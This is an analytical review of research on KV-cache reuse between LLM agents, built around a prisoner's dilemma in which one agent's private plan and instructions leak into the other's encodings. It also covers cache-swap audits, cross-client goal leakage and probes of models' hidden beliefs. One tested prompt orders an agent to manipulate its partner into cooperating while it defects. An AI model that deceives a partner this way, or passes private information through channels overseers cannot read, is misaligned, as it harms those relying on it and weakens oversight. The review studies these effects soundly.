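The leak can affect Bob's decision indirectly by changing the conversation. For example, leaked encodings might make his first message more distrustful, Alice might then reply less warmly, and Bob might defect because of her reply. A person reading the transcript could see why he defected, even though the leak led to that reply. The measured falls combine such indirect effects with any direct influence of the encodings on his final decision.

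Pairing games that started from the same plans seems to have added little precision. The published intervals extend about 5 to 6 points either side of the estimated change, almost exactly as they would for two unrelated sets of 500 games with the same cooperation rates. This suggests that Bob's choice in any one game depended heavily on the later conversation and on random variation in the model's output.

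A stricter comparison would keep the whole conversation fixed and change only the encodings behind Alice's words. Bai and Eisner fixed the text this way when they timed their mathematics workflows, but they do not report doing so for the prisoner's dilemma.

Bai and Eisner describe the leak from Alice to Bob but do not say whether Alice's model also reused the encodings of Bob's utterances. Their method normally reuses a message's encodings wherever the message appears, which suggests that Alice's model did. If so, traces of Bob's private plan could have leaked to Alice and changed what she said, and his choices would reflect both leaks.

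With no explicit strategy, Alice cooperated in 82 per cent of baseline games and 76 per cent of leaked games in the separate test of 100 games. Chance alone could easily produce a 6-point difference in a sample of that size.

### One model, one set of prompts and one decision

All the results for Alice and Bob come from Llama 3.1 8B. Bai and Eisner also tested Qwen3, but only on mathematics.

Many other models cooperate less to begin with. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests based on game theory, includes 490 prisoner's dilemmas that give only the payoffs, with no story. On average, the models tested defected about 91 per cent of the time, so their cooperation could fall by only about 9 points, much less than the 26-point fall with a defecting Alice.

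Models also differ in how they react to a change in communication. Buscemi and colleagues gave pairs of agents selfish personalities and compared messages in English with messages made only of numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, English increased cooperation between copies of GPT-4o but reduced it between copies of DeepSeek-V3, where cooperation was 33 per cent with English and above 54 per cent with every kind of numerical message. Since a visible change in communication had opposite effects on two models, a hidden one might too.

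The wording of the game may matter as much as the model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) kept the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and changed only how the instructions presented the game. A moral tone generally produced more cooperation than standard game-theory language or an emphasis on risk. *GT-HarmBench* found that adding numerical payoffs to a realistic story reduced how often models chose the best action for the group, by 10.6 points on average. The choices of Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, while those of the related Llama 3.2 3B shifted by 15 to 30 points.

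Bai and Eisner used one wording of the game, and only the defecting Alice had orders to manipulate Bob. Bob's cooperation may therefore have fallen more with her because of the order to defect, the talk of manipulation, or both.

The results may not carry over to repeated play. Affonso found that in ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round and never in the last. A leak that changes Bob's choice in a single, final round might therefore have a different effect in an earlier round, when he could still lose Alice's future cooperation by defecting.

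## Leaking only the system prompt or only the plan

In the leaked condition, Alice's utterances carry traces of both her system prompt and her private plan, so either text could have made Bob cooperate less. To test their idea that Bob becomes more self-interested when Alice considers defecting, Bai and Eisner ran an ablation in which only one of the two texts could leak. They concluded that the results "weakly support" the idea.

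### How Bai and Eisner separated the two texts

Each message in their system has a list of "parents", the earlier messages that its tokens may attend to. For the ablation, Bai and Eisner encoded Alice's utterances again with a shorter list:

1. Alice's model writes an utterance with her system prompt, her plan and the conversation so far in view.
2. The software encodes the finished words a second time, letting them attend only to her system prompt or only to her plan.
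3. Bob's model receives the second set of encodings instead of the first.

| Condition | What Alice's words attend to in the version Bob receives |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Bob's system prompt and plan, and the conversation so far |
| Leak System | Alice's system prompt |
| Leak Plan | Alice's plan |
| Leak Both | Alice's system prompt and plan, and the conversation so far |

Leak Both is the ordinary leaked condition. The ablation changes only what information the encodings carry, so in every condition the system prompt and the plan can both still influence Bob through what Alice says.

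It may also remove some public context. If Alice's words attend strictly to one private text, as Bai and Eisner describe, her second utterance no longer attends to what Bob said before it. Leak System and Leak Plan would then block some information that Leak Both does not.

### Bob's choices under each leak

Bai and Eisner plot the shift in Bob's cooperation rate from the baseline and describe the directions, but they don't list the rates. When only Alice's system prompt leaked, adding "always cooperate" to it made Bob somewhat more likely to cooperate, and adding "always defect" made him far more likely to defect. The pattern was the same when only her plan leaked. When Alice wasn't told to defect, leaking her plan lowered Bob's cooperation more than leaking her system prompt did.

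The first of these findings compares a leaked prompt containing "always cooperate" with a leaked prompt that lacks it, so it does not show that Bob cooperated more than in the baseline. Some of that difference also comes from Alice's open messages. In the full leak, Bob cooperated 14.3 points more often with an Alice ordered to cooperate than with one who had no instruction, but 9.4 of those points also appeared in the baseline. When Alice was ordered to defect, the difference was 17.2 points, of which 5.5 appeared in the baseline. Comparing shifts from the baseline, as the chart allows, removes the part of the difference that was present without the leak.

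Leaking Alice's system prompt without an added instruction is close to a placebo, because the prompt is the same as Bob's except for the name and reveals nothing about what she will do. If this leak alone lowers Bob's cooperation, he cannot be reacting to a secret about her strategy, and a side effect of reusing the cache is more likely. The further drop when the prompt contains an order to defect is better evidence that the content matters, because the software handles the encodings the same way in both cases.

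The comparison between plan and prompt is less certain. Bai and Eisner report intervals comparing each leak with the baseline, but no direct test of one partial leak against the other. With 500 games in each condition and cooperation near 70 per cent, the difference between two rates would have a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points either way, so chance could explain a small gap.

### Does talk of defection make Bob selfish?

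Bai and Eisner suggest that Alice's plan may have the larger effect because it discusses defection more seriously than the basic prompt does. If Bob responds to the discussion of defection rather than to Alice's conclusion, a leaked plan could make him defect more often even when she has decided to cooperate.

The effect of "always cooperate" is harder to explain by self-interest alone. A selfish Bob who learned that Alice was certain to cooperate would still defect, because defecting would earn him 5 points instead of 3. If the leaked instruction makes him more cooperative, he may be returning her goodwill, copying the instruction, or seeing less talk of defection. Only the last possibility closely fits the proposed explanation.

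Bai and Eisner did not measure how seriously Alice considers defection in her plans. Researchers could score each plan for this and check whether Bob's cooperation fell most in the games with the highest-scoring plans. They could also replace the passages about defection with equally long passages on another subject and keep Alice's utterances the same. If the explanation is right, leaking the edited plans should lower Bob's cooperation much less than leaking the originals does.

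An experiment with visible text suggests that reminding a model of the game's logic is not enough to make it selfish. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prisoner's dilemma prompts with and without a hint that the equilibrium is for both players to defect. Removing the hint changed none of the cooperation rates. But a partner who is considering betrayal may affect a model differently from a statement about game theory, and the models in this experiment were not in Bob's situation.

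### Traces of the prompt in the plan

Alice's plan may repeat her instructions, so the similar results for the two partial leaks are not independent confirmations.

The plan's encodings may also carry the prompt. Let S be the text of the system prompt, P the text of the plan and U an utterance. Because the plan's tokens attend to the prompt as the model writes them, the stored encoding of the plan depends on both texts:

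E_P = f(P, S).

In Leak Plan, the utterance attends to the plan, which gives

E_U = g(U, E_P) = g(U, f(P, S)).

The system prompt can therefore influence the encoding of the utterance even though the utterance never attends to it directly. In Leak System, the plan has no such indirect influence, because the prompt comes before the plan.

Leaking only the plan's text would require a second copy of the plan, encoded without the system prompt as a parent. Bai and Eisner mention re-encoding only Alice's output for Bob, which suggests that the plan kept its original encodings, but they do not state this. Their code is public on GitHub (tjbai/choreo), and the list of parents it gives the plan in this ablation would show which encodings were used.

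An experiment on a different system shows that such traces can reveal a specific fact. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B a prompt that stated a family name and then presented a passage. They stored only the passage's encodings, reused them in a new prompt without the name, and asked the model for the name. They tried 100 common American and Japanese surnames three times each, and the model gave the right name at least once for 35 of them. When the original prompt contained no name, none leaked.

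In this experiment, the passage corresponds to Alice's plan and the name to her system prompt. The stored passage ended with a request to repeat the name, which may have encouraged the model to carry the name into the passage's encodings. Alice's planning prompt could have a similar effect, since asking her to think through her strategy gives the model a reason to draw on her instructions. In Leak Plan, however, the trace must also pass through the encoding of an utterance before it reaches Bob, and his model is much smaller. The surname result makes a trace of the system prompt plausible, but it doesn't show how much any such trace changed Bob's choices.

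Ikeda and colleagues responded by encoding reusable documents in a separate request with no user-specific text before them. The same remedy here would be to encode Alice's plan by itself. If the plan-only leak then affected Bob less, the difference would show how much the hidden trace of the prompt had contributed.

### What the order to defect also contains

The two instructions differ in more than the choice they require.

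| Part of the instruction | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Required choice | "COOPERATE", whatever Bob says or does | "DEFECT", whatever Bob says or does |
| Conduct in the conversation | Talk naturally and "build trust" | Talk naturally and "manipulate Bob into cooperating" |
| Ultimate goal | "establish mutual cooperation" | "maximize points" by defecting while Bob cooperates |

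The order to cooperate has 48 words and the order to defect has 47, so length cannot explain the difference between their effects. But leaking the defecting Alice's prompt reveals her intended choice, her intent to deceive and her selfish goal all at once. The goal matters for Bai and Eisner's explanation because Bob's own prompt never tells him to maximise points. If he becomes more self-interested, he may be following that instruction from Alice's prompt instead of reacting to learning that she might defect.

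Four versions of the instruction would separate the choice from the deception:

| | Build trust | Manipulate Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Honest cooperation | Cooperation with manipulation |
| **Always defect** | Defection without an order to manipulate | Defection with manipulation |

All four prompts should state the same ultimate goal, and another pair could vary only the goal. Alice should say the same words in every version, so that only the encodings differ. Bob should cooperate less in the bottom row if he responds to her intended choice, and less in the right-hand column if he responds to the deception.

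The instructions also address Alice as "you". Bob runs on the same model and receives his own instructions in the same form, so the model might treat a trace of "You must ALWAYS choose to DEFECT" as an order to Bob. This would produce the pattern in the prompt-only leak without Bob learning anything about Alice. Rewriting the order as "Alice must always choose to defect" would help test this.

A simpler possibility is that the leak makes one word more likely, since the instructions print COOPERATE or DEFECT in capitals, exactly as Bob must write his final decision. But the overall balance of words cannot explain the results. The basic system prompt contains three words for cooperating and three for defecting. The order to defect raises both counts to five, yet Bob became far more likely to defect. The order to cooperate raises the count for cooperating to seven and leaves the count for defecting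 at three.

Neutral labels would reduce the influence of particular words. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* replaces "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" in its most heavily disguised version of the game. Researchers could also give Alice and Bob opposite labels, so that "Square" means defect for Alice and cooperate for Bob. If Bob merely copied the leaked word, he would then cooperate when Alice had been told to defect.

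### Length, position and shares of attention

The plan is also in the model's own words, unlike the system prompt, which people wrote. The plan comes later, closer to the conversation, and may differ greatly from the prompt in length. Any of these differences could strengthen the plan's influence, whether or not Alice discusses defection in it.

Removing one text also increases the attention available to the other, because attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose that a word in Alice's opening message gives a weight of 0.2 to her system prompt, 0.5 to her plan and 0.3 to the message itself. If the software hides the plan and nothing else changes, the prompt's share becomes

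0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

The prompt now has twice its former weight, so Leak System may overstate how much the prompt contributes to the effect of Leak Both. For the same reason, the effects of the two partial leaks may not add up to the effect of Leak Both.

A fairer comparison would keep both texts in place and change the content of one. For example, researchers could replace Alice's plan with neutral text of the same length, or with a plan from another game. The second option is the kind of mismatched control that Cheng and colleagues require before crediting an effect to transmitted content. Researchers would need to encode the replacement after the same system prompt, so that both versions carried any trace of the prompt. If Bob's choices still differed, that would be evidence that the content of the plan mattered, separately from its length and position.

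## Whether the partner worked out the other agent's strategy

Bob's extra defections could suggest that he read Alice's plan and protected himself. If so, Alice's private text must have affected his choice, he must have formed a correct belief about what she would do, and he must have defected because of that belief.

The cooperation rates are evidence only that the private text affected Bob. A leaked plan could push him towards defection through priming, where exposure to talk of defection changes his behaviour without his forming any belief about Alice. Strategy inference requires Bob to form a correct belief about Alice and base his choice on it. Bai and Eisner looked for such a belief by asking Bob what he thought Alice would do.

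### Bob's predictions

In an additional experiment, Bob was asked after the conversation to predict Alice's decision. The results cover 100 games for each version of Alice's prompt in each condition, so the percentages below are also numbers of games.

| Alice's instruction | Condition | Alice cooperated | Bob predicted cooperation | Bob's prediction was correct | Bob predicted cooperation and defected | Bob predicted defection and defected |
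|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit strategy | Baseline | 82 | 84 | 80 | 13 | 6 |
| No explicit strategy | Leaked | 76 | 76 | 79 | 18 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | Baseline | 100 | 96 | 98 | 14 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | Leaked | 99 | 88 | 89 | 15 | 4 |
| Always defect | Baseline | 0 | 70 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| Always defect | Leaked | 2 | 55 | 45 | 27 | 32 |

Bai and Eisner found "no evidence that Bob actually discerns Alice's strategy". Bob predicted defection more often when Alice's plan was leaked to him, whatever her instructions were, but Bai and Eisner describe this shift as non-significant.

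When Alice had orders to defect, Bob's predictions of cooperation fell from 70 to 55 per cent, so his accuracy rose from 30 to 45 per cent. His predictions of cooperation also fell when she had orders to cooperate, from 96 to 88 per cent, which made him less accurate. If Bob had simply become better at reading Alice, he would have predicted defection more often only when she was going to defect.

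Some of the published accuracy figures do not fit the other columns. In the baseline, the Alice told to cooperate did so in every game and Bob predicted cooperation in 96 per cent of them, so his accuracy should be 96 per cent, not 98. In the leaked games with no explicit strategy, Alice cooperated as often as Bob predicted, so he must have wrongly predicted cooperation as often as he wrongly predicted defection. His total number of mistakes would then be even, and so would the number of correct predictions in 100 games, but the published figure is 79. After fine-tuning, the published accuracy with the cooperating Alice is 92 per cent, but the other columns allow at most 86.

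Unreadable answers could explain all three. For example, if Bai and Eisner left out two unreadable baseline predictions when they calculated Bob's accuracy, 96 correct answers out of the remaining 98 would give 98 per cent. The main calculations about Bob's choices rely on the figures for the defecting Alice, which are consistent with one another.

Bai and Eisner do not publish game-by-game results for this experiment, so the calculations below are rough. They use the rounded percentages, treat each set of 100 games as independent and ignore any pairing between them.

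### More suspicion or better judgement

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates two reasons why someone's answers might change. *Sensitivity* is how well the person can tell two situations apart, and *bias* is their readiness to give one answer rather than the other. According to *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, people can change how much evidence they require before saying "yes" (their criterion) without any change in sensitivity.

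Researchers apply the same distinction to trust. *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem* describes a task in which people judge whether faces look trustworthy. Someone who calls more faces untrustworthy will correctly identify more of the untrustworthy ones but will also wrongly reject more of the others. A researcher needs to look at the answers for both kinds of face to tell whether that person is a better judge or just more suspicious.

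For Bob, let a "hit" be a prediction of defection when Alice has orders to defect, and a "false alarm" the same prediction when she has orders to cooperate. With H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the standard measure of sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, and lower rates become negative. If Bob predicted defection equally often against both Alices, d′ would be 0.

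In the baseline, H is 0.30 and F is 0.04, so

d′ = −0.524 + 1.751 ≈ 1.23.

With the leak, H is 0.45 and F is 0.12, so

d′ = −0.126 + 1.175 ≈ 1.05.

Bob could already tell the two Alices apart to some extent from the conversation, and the leak did not measurably improve his ability to do so. His measured ability fell by 0.18 with the leak, but the standard error is about 0.33, so the fall could easily be chance. The data are also compatible with a modest improvement of up to about 0.5.

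His bias changed more clearly. One measure of the criterion is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where a lower value means that Bob needs less evidence to predict defection. It fell from 1.14 to 0.65, which is nearly three standard errors. The leak therefore seems to have made Bob more suspicious without making him a better judge.

The leak widened the gap in Bob's raw prediction rates, but this does not require any gain in sensitivity. Bob predicted defection more often against the defecting Alice than against the cooperating one, by 26 percentage points in the baseline and 33 with the leak. A change in bias can widen this gap by itself, because rates near zero have little room to differ. With Bob's baseline sensitivity and the lower criterion, the theory predicts a gap of about 38 points, which is larger than the one observed.

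### How much the changed predictions explain

Even if Bob got no better at telling when Alice would defect from when she would cooperate, he might have defected more because he more often expected her to defect. The games with the defecting Alice allow a test of this, because his defections rose sharply there, from 30 to 59 per 100 games.

| Games in which Alice had orders to defect | Bob predicted cooperation | Bob predicted defection |
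|---|---|---|
| Baseline: defections / games | 17 / 70 (24%) | 13 / 30 (43%) |
| Leaked: defections / games | 27 / 55 (49%) | 32 / 45 (71%) |

Let p be the share of games in which Bob predicts cooperation. Let r₁ be his defection rate in those games and r₂ his defection rate when he predicts defection. His overall defection rate is

D = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂.

Suppose the leak had changed only his predictions, so that p fell from 0.70 to 0.55 while he responded to each prediction as he did in the baseline. Then

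D = 0.55 × 0.243 + 0.45 × 0.433 ≈ 0.33.

If Bob had made the same predictions as in the leaked games but responded to them as he did in the baseline, he would have defected in about 33 games per 100, only 3 more than in the baseline. He actually defected in 59. With his baseline predictions and his responses from the leaked games, he would have defected in about 56, so the change in predictions again accounts for only about 3 games.

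Most of the rise therefore came from Bob defecting more often whatever he predicted. His defection rate rose by 25 points when he expected cooperation and by 28 when he expected defection, and each increase is more than two standard errors. Both with and without the leak, he defected about 20 points more often when he expected defection than when he expected cooperation. But his predictions may not have caused his choices, because a cold message from Alice could make him both expect defection and choose it.

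Priming fits this pattern better than the explanation that Bob infers Alice's strategy and acts on his stated prediction of her move. If traces of an order to defect make Bob more likely to answer "defect", they could make him defect more often whatever he expects Alice to do, and also make him predict more often that she will defect.

One weakness of the decomposition is that Bob had to predict either cooperation or defection, so his prediction didn't show how confident he was. He might have gone from being almost sure that Alice would cooperate to thinking it only slightly more likely than not, and defected for that reason while still predicting cooperation. The decomposition would then count a change in his belief as a change in how he responded to the same belief. Recording the probability the model gave to each answer would show whether this happened.

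### The case for some inference

Nineteen of the 29 extra defections against the defecting Alice came in games where Bob predicted defection, almost always correctly. Those predictions don't explain all 19, because Bob's higher defection rate would have added about 8 such games even if he had predicted defection no more often than before.

The leak probably did change Bob's predictions, despite the label "non-significant". His predictions of cooperation fell by 8, 8 and 15 points for the three versions of Alice's prompt. These falls are about 1.4, 2.1 and 2.2 standard errors, so whether each one passes the usual threshold may depend on the test. Across all the games, his predictions of cooperation fell from 250 in 300 to 219 in 300, with a z of about 3. But they fell against both Alices, so this is better evidence that the leak made Bob suspicious than that he worked out Alice's strategy.

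The games in which Alice had no explicit strategy are in some ways a fairer test of inference, because she sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected under the same instructions. Bob could not do well just by detecting an instruction to cooperate or defect. The published totals imply that he predicted 7 of her 18 defections in the baseline and 13 or 14 of 24 with the leak, depending on whether the odd figure of 79 correct predictions should be 78 or 80. His false alarms rose only slightly, from 11 per cent of the games in which she cooperated to about 14 per cent. His d′ rose from about 0.95 to between 1.15 and 1.35.

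We would expect this result if Bob had learned something from Alice's plan, but there were so few defections that the standard error of the change is nearly 0.5, larger than the change itself. Telling a real improvement from chance would require a much larger sample of such games.

With the leak, Bob's choices also reflected Alice's orders more closely than his predictions did. In this experiment, the leak raised his defections by 29 per 100 games against the defecting Alice and by only 2 against the cooperating one. If we count each of his defections as a prediction that Alice would defect, d′ rises from 0.43 to 1.11, or about 2.4 standard errors. So information about Alice's orders may have reached Bob's choices without improving his stated predictions. This supports the claim that her private text affected him. It could also mean that he had a belief that his predictions did not express.

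### What a stated prediction can reveal

A language model's answer about its partner may not match the information that shaped its choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared three models' reports about hidden features of a game with what researchers could decode from the models' internal states. One of the models was Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative of Bob's model. The researchers decoded the states with linear probes, which are simple statistical models trained to estimate a quantity, such as an opponent's strategy, from the numbers inside the network.

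The decoded estimates were more accurate than the models' own reports in four of five tasks. Bob's model might therefore contain information about Alice's intentions that his predictions do not show, and researchers could train a probe on its internal states to look for it. Finding it would not prove that Bob used it. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the internal states to represent a different opponent strategy, the models' play in repeated games moved in the expected direction in only about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They also warn that models can produce plausible reports that have no causal connection to their internal computation.

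In *Position*, a paper on how researchers test models' understanding of others, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. They found that a model can have one without the other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against partners that always made the same move, Mixtral 8x7B predicted 97.8 per cent of those moves but earned 0.95 points per round less than the best possible play. If it had acted on its own predictions, the shortfall would have been only 0.10 points.

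The opposite also happened in rock, paper, scissors, where a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 played a partner that never changed its move. The model predicted only 64 per cent of the moves correctly but played almost perfectly, so its behaviour had adapted to the partner better than its predictions suggested. Bob's poor predictions are therefore weak evidence that the model had no useful information about Alice. Even good predictions would have been weak evidence that he acted on such information.

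The prisoner's dilemma makes it especially hard to tell whether a belief guided a choice. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) counts an action as consistent with a stated belief if no other action would earn more, given that belief. This check is useful in many games, but in a single prisoner's dilemma defection always earns more, so only defection can pass, whatever Bob believes. By this measure, the leak would raise Bob's consistency against the defecting Alice from 30 to 59 per cent only because he defected more often.

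Beliefs are more useful in repeated games. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) found in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* that a model's estimate of its opponent's strategy tends to settle before its choice does in these games.

Asking for a prediction may also change how Bob plays. Bai and Eisner do not say whether he made his prediction before or after his final choice. If he made it first, the question could have prompted him to think more about Alice, and he would have had his answer in view when he decided. When Alice had no explicit strategy, he defected in 23 per cent of leaked games in this experiment, compared with 36 per cent in the main one, a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. The corresponding baseline figures were much closer, at 19 and 22 per cent, so the question may have weakened the leak's effect in those games.

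### Choices and predictions after fine-tuning

Bai and Eisner report that fine-tuning reversed the leak's effect on Bob's choices but not on his predictions, most clearly when he played against the defecting Alice. This is further evidence that his choices did not depend mainly on his stated predictions.

| Games in which Alice had orders to defect | Baseline | Leaked | Leaked, after fine-tuning |
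|---|---|---|---|
| Bob predicted defection | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| Bob defected | 30% | 59% | 37% |
| Bob defected when he predicted cooperation | 24% | 49% | 23% |
| Bob defected when he predicted defection | 43% | 71% | 58% |

After fine-tuning, Bob was still almost as suspicious as he had been with the leak, but he defected much less. When he expected cooperation, his defection rate returned to its baseline level. If his suspicion had caused most of the extra defections, they should have persisted along with it.

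The other two versions of Alice's prompt gave mixed results. When Alice was told to cooperate, Bob's predictions of cooperation fell further, from 88 to 84 per cent. When she had no explicit strategy, they recovered fully, from 76 to 87 per cent, which is an exception to Bai and Eisner's summary. In both cases Bob defected slightly more often after fine-tuning, but in the main experiment, which had five times as many games, fine-tuning reduced his defections for every version of the prompt. Differences of a few points between sets of 100 games could easily be due to chance.

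Bai and Eisner suggest that the predictions did not recover because training never included them. In the training games, nobody asks Bob what Alice will do, so the model could learn to choose as it did in the baseline while the leaked encodings still affected its predictions.

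## Controls that could separate private content from side effects of the cache

A reused cache can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't use the private facts behind it. Researchers can test for this by keeping the cache in place and changing only the private content. Bai and Eisner did not run this control in the prisoner's dilemma, but other studies from 2026 have used such controls on other tasks.

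### Effects that do not depend on the private facts

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, had a model solve school mathematics problems with no message, with a cache that another agent had produced for the same problem, or with a cache produced for a different problem. For Qwen3-4B, the right cache lowered accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. That small total hid two larger effects. A cache from the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right cache did 5.17 points better than the wrong one:

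−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17.

Receiving any cache did harm, but the relevant content offset nearly all of that harm. With the larger Qwen3-8B, both estimated effects had the opposite sign.

A cache can also carry one model's way of answering over to another. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) tested an early version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from before the training that turns a model into an assistant. They gave it a list of records and told it to return only one requested value. With its own cache, it usually repeated the question and scored 0 per cent. With a cache that the fully trained version had made from the same text, it scored 91.15 per cent on lists of about 2,000 tokens. The text and the early model's weights were the same in both cases.

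Chen, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRemedy*, tested a case closer to that of Alice and Bob, in which the agents have conflicting instructions. They gave two agents the same passage but different tasks, and let one agent reuse encodings made under the other's instructions. In a task about finding different perspectives in a text, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 85.91 to 2.27 per cent when it answered without written reasoning. With reasoning, it fell from 90 to about 71 per cent.

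In another task by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to find the division of books, hats and balls worth most to it. An agent with a reused cache sometimes counted the other agent's share as its own. When they repeated the agent's own instructions after the reused passage, its accuracy with reasoning rose from 79 to 99 per cent. Bob's model might similarly treat Alice's order to defect as Bob's.

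These results do not show how much of the damage came from the other agent's instructions, because the reused passage had also lost the influence of the receiving agent's own instructions. The same happens when Bob's model reuses Alice's words. Encoding the passage under a neutral instruction would have separated the two causes.

### Swapping one question's cache for another's

Cheng and colleagues audited LatentMAS, a system in which agents running on the same model pass their caches along a chain. They replaced the cache just before the last agent received it and left everything else unchanged.

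The tests used two kinds of task. In the first, the receiver needed a private fact. The sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up code word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given code word. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The second kind was standard benchmarks, such as the medical exam questions in MedQA, which the receiver could try to answer without the sender's information. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B.

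| Cache supplied | Private-fact task | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| True: made for this question | 100% | 75.2% |
| Mismatched: made for another question | 11–12% | 74.8% |
| No private information: made from irrelevant pairings | 23–25% | Not applicable |
| Zeroed: same size, every number set to zero | About 2% | 60.5% |
| Random: noise with a matching average and spread | Not run | 0% |
| No cache | Not run | 64.2% |

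The comparison between the true and mismatched caches gives what Cheng and colleagues call the pairing effect:

τ = E[Y | do(C := Cᵢ)] − E[Y | do(C := C_π(i))].

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average. Cᵢ is the cache made for question i, and π(i) is a different question from the same batch. The "do" means the researchers insert that cache themselves and hold everything else fixed. π only reshuffles the caches within a batch, so both conditions use the same set of caches. Any difference between the conditions must come from which cache goes with which question, not from one set being malformed or unusual.

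In the private-fact task, the pairing effect was 88.9 points. The gap between the true cache and the one with no private information was smaller, at 75.7 points, because the receiver used the content of the mismatched cache and was misled by it. With a mismatched cache, about 64 per cent of the receiver's answers matched the correct answer to the question the cache came from, compared with 21 to 23 per cent when the cache held only irrelevant pairings.

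On MedQA, zeroing the cache cost 14.7 points, which on its own might suggest that the receiver relied on what the sender had worked out. But a mismatched cache cost only 0.4 points. The runs with no cache allow a finer split:

14.68 = 3.68 + 10.60 + 0.40.

The zeroed cache itself lowered the score by 3.68 points, any well-formed cache raised it by 10.60, and using the right one added 0.40. Some of the general benefit came from better-formatted answers. Without a cache, the scoring software could not read 554 of 2,500 answers, compared with 34 with the true cache.

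Similarly, Bob's forecast of Alice's choice is a better place to look for use of her private content than his own choice is. The forecast has a correct answer, and when Alice hides an intention to defect, her plan contains evidence that may be missing from her words. Bob can make his own choice without knowing her plan, and no choice is "correct" in the sense that Y requires.

LatentMAS hands over the sender's whole cache, so its near-perfect transfer in the private-fact task does not mean that Bob could read Alice's plan as easily. Less complete channels transferred less in the same audit. The pairing effect was only 7 to 11 points with a system that passes on 11 of 36 layers. Cheng and colleagues detected no pairing effect with a system that translates a cache from one model to another, although the translated caches still produced much higher accuracy than zeroed ones.

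The audit also has no result for Bob's model, Llama 3.1 8B. Cheng and colleagues planned to test it but dropped it after the smaller Llama 3.2 3B produced incoherent text. A LatentMAS step that feeds the model's internal states back into it caused the problem. Without that step, the smaller model wrote coherently with an inserted cache, so the failure does not show that Llama models cannot use one.

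### Goals that cross between two clients

In *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026) studied one agent that serves two clients with opposing goals, such as ready cash and long-term growth. The agent, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, processed both clients' messages through a single cache. It then chose one of three options for one client: one that suited that client, one that suited the other client, or a compromise.

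The researchers counted only cases in which the model served the client correctly when the rival was absent. Of 150 such decisions, 22.0 per cent departed from the current client's goal. The model picked the rival's option in 11.3 per cent of the decisions and the compromise in 10.7 per cent.

Interference also arose when the model reprocessed the whole conversation from text, so caching was not its only cause. In this version, the model picked the rival's option in 2.6 per cent of early decisions for each client, and in 7.7 per cent of late decisions for one client and 15.8 per cent for the other. These rates do not show whether caching increased interference, because the cached and reprocessed versions formatted the conversation differently. Both versions included the rival's goal in the model's input, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, reprocessing removes Alice's plan from what Bob's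 model can access.

Gupta and colleagues next trained linear probes on the cached encoding of a goal's words to predict which client the goal belonged to. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen goal of one client above a randomly chosen goal of the other, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.481 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.982 at layer 15. Each goal appeared under both clients, and the probes' input excluded the client labels, so the probes could not succeed by recognising a goal or a label. The encoding of a goal's words therefore contained information about the goal's owner that came from the surrounding text.

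A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the cache and measured the effect on the decision. Their measure was

M = log P(client's option) − log P(rival's option).

A rise in M means the model's preference has moved towards the current client. The table shows the average change in M after parts of the cache were set to zero. An attention head is one of several units within a layer, each with its own queries and attention weights.

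| Part of the cache set to zero | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's goal, all heads in layers 12–20 | +0.464 | +0.704 |
| Rival's goal, the three heads per layer with the best probe scores (layers 9–20) | +0.224 | +0.138 |
| Rival's goal, three other heads per layer, chosen at random | +0.087 | +0.030 |
| Current client's own goal, the three heads with the best probe scores | −0.363 | −0.511 |

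The changes in the first row correspond to multiplying the odds of the client's option over the rival's by about 1.6 for keys and 2.0 for values. Zeroing the values also corrected 23 of the 166 decisions that had not favoured the current client, and every decision that had already favoured the client continued to do so.

The comparison with random heads shows that the effect depended on which heads were changed, and the last row shows that it also depended on whose goal was removed. If any damage to the cache had pushed the model towards the current client, removing that client's own goal would have done so too. Instead, it pushed the model away from that client in all 20 scenarios.

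As a further control, Gupta and colleagues zeroed an equal number of the rival's tokens from outside the goal statements. In layers 12–20, removing the goal raised M by 0.122 more than this did for keys and 0.283 more for values. Removing the other text must therefore still have raised M by about 0.34 and 0.42, more than half of the original effect. That text may have carried traces of the goal, or removing any of the rival's text may raise M.

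The interventions also don't show why the goals interfered. The model may have assigned a goal to the wrong client, retrieved the rival's goal when it was irrelevant, or matched both goals to the right clients but still used both in the decision. Similarly, Bob might correctly attribute an order to Alice and still be influenced by it.

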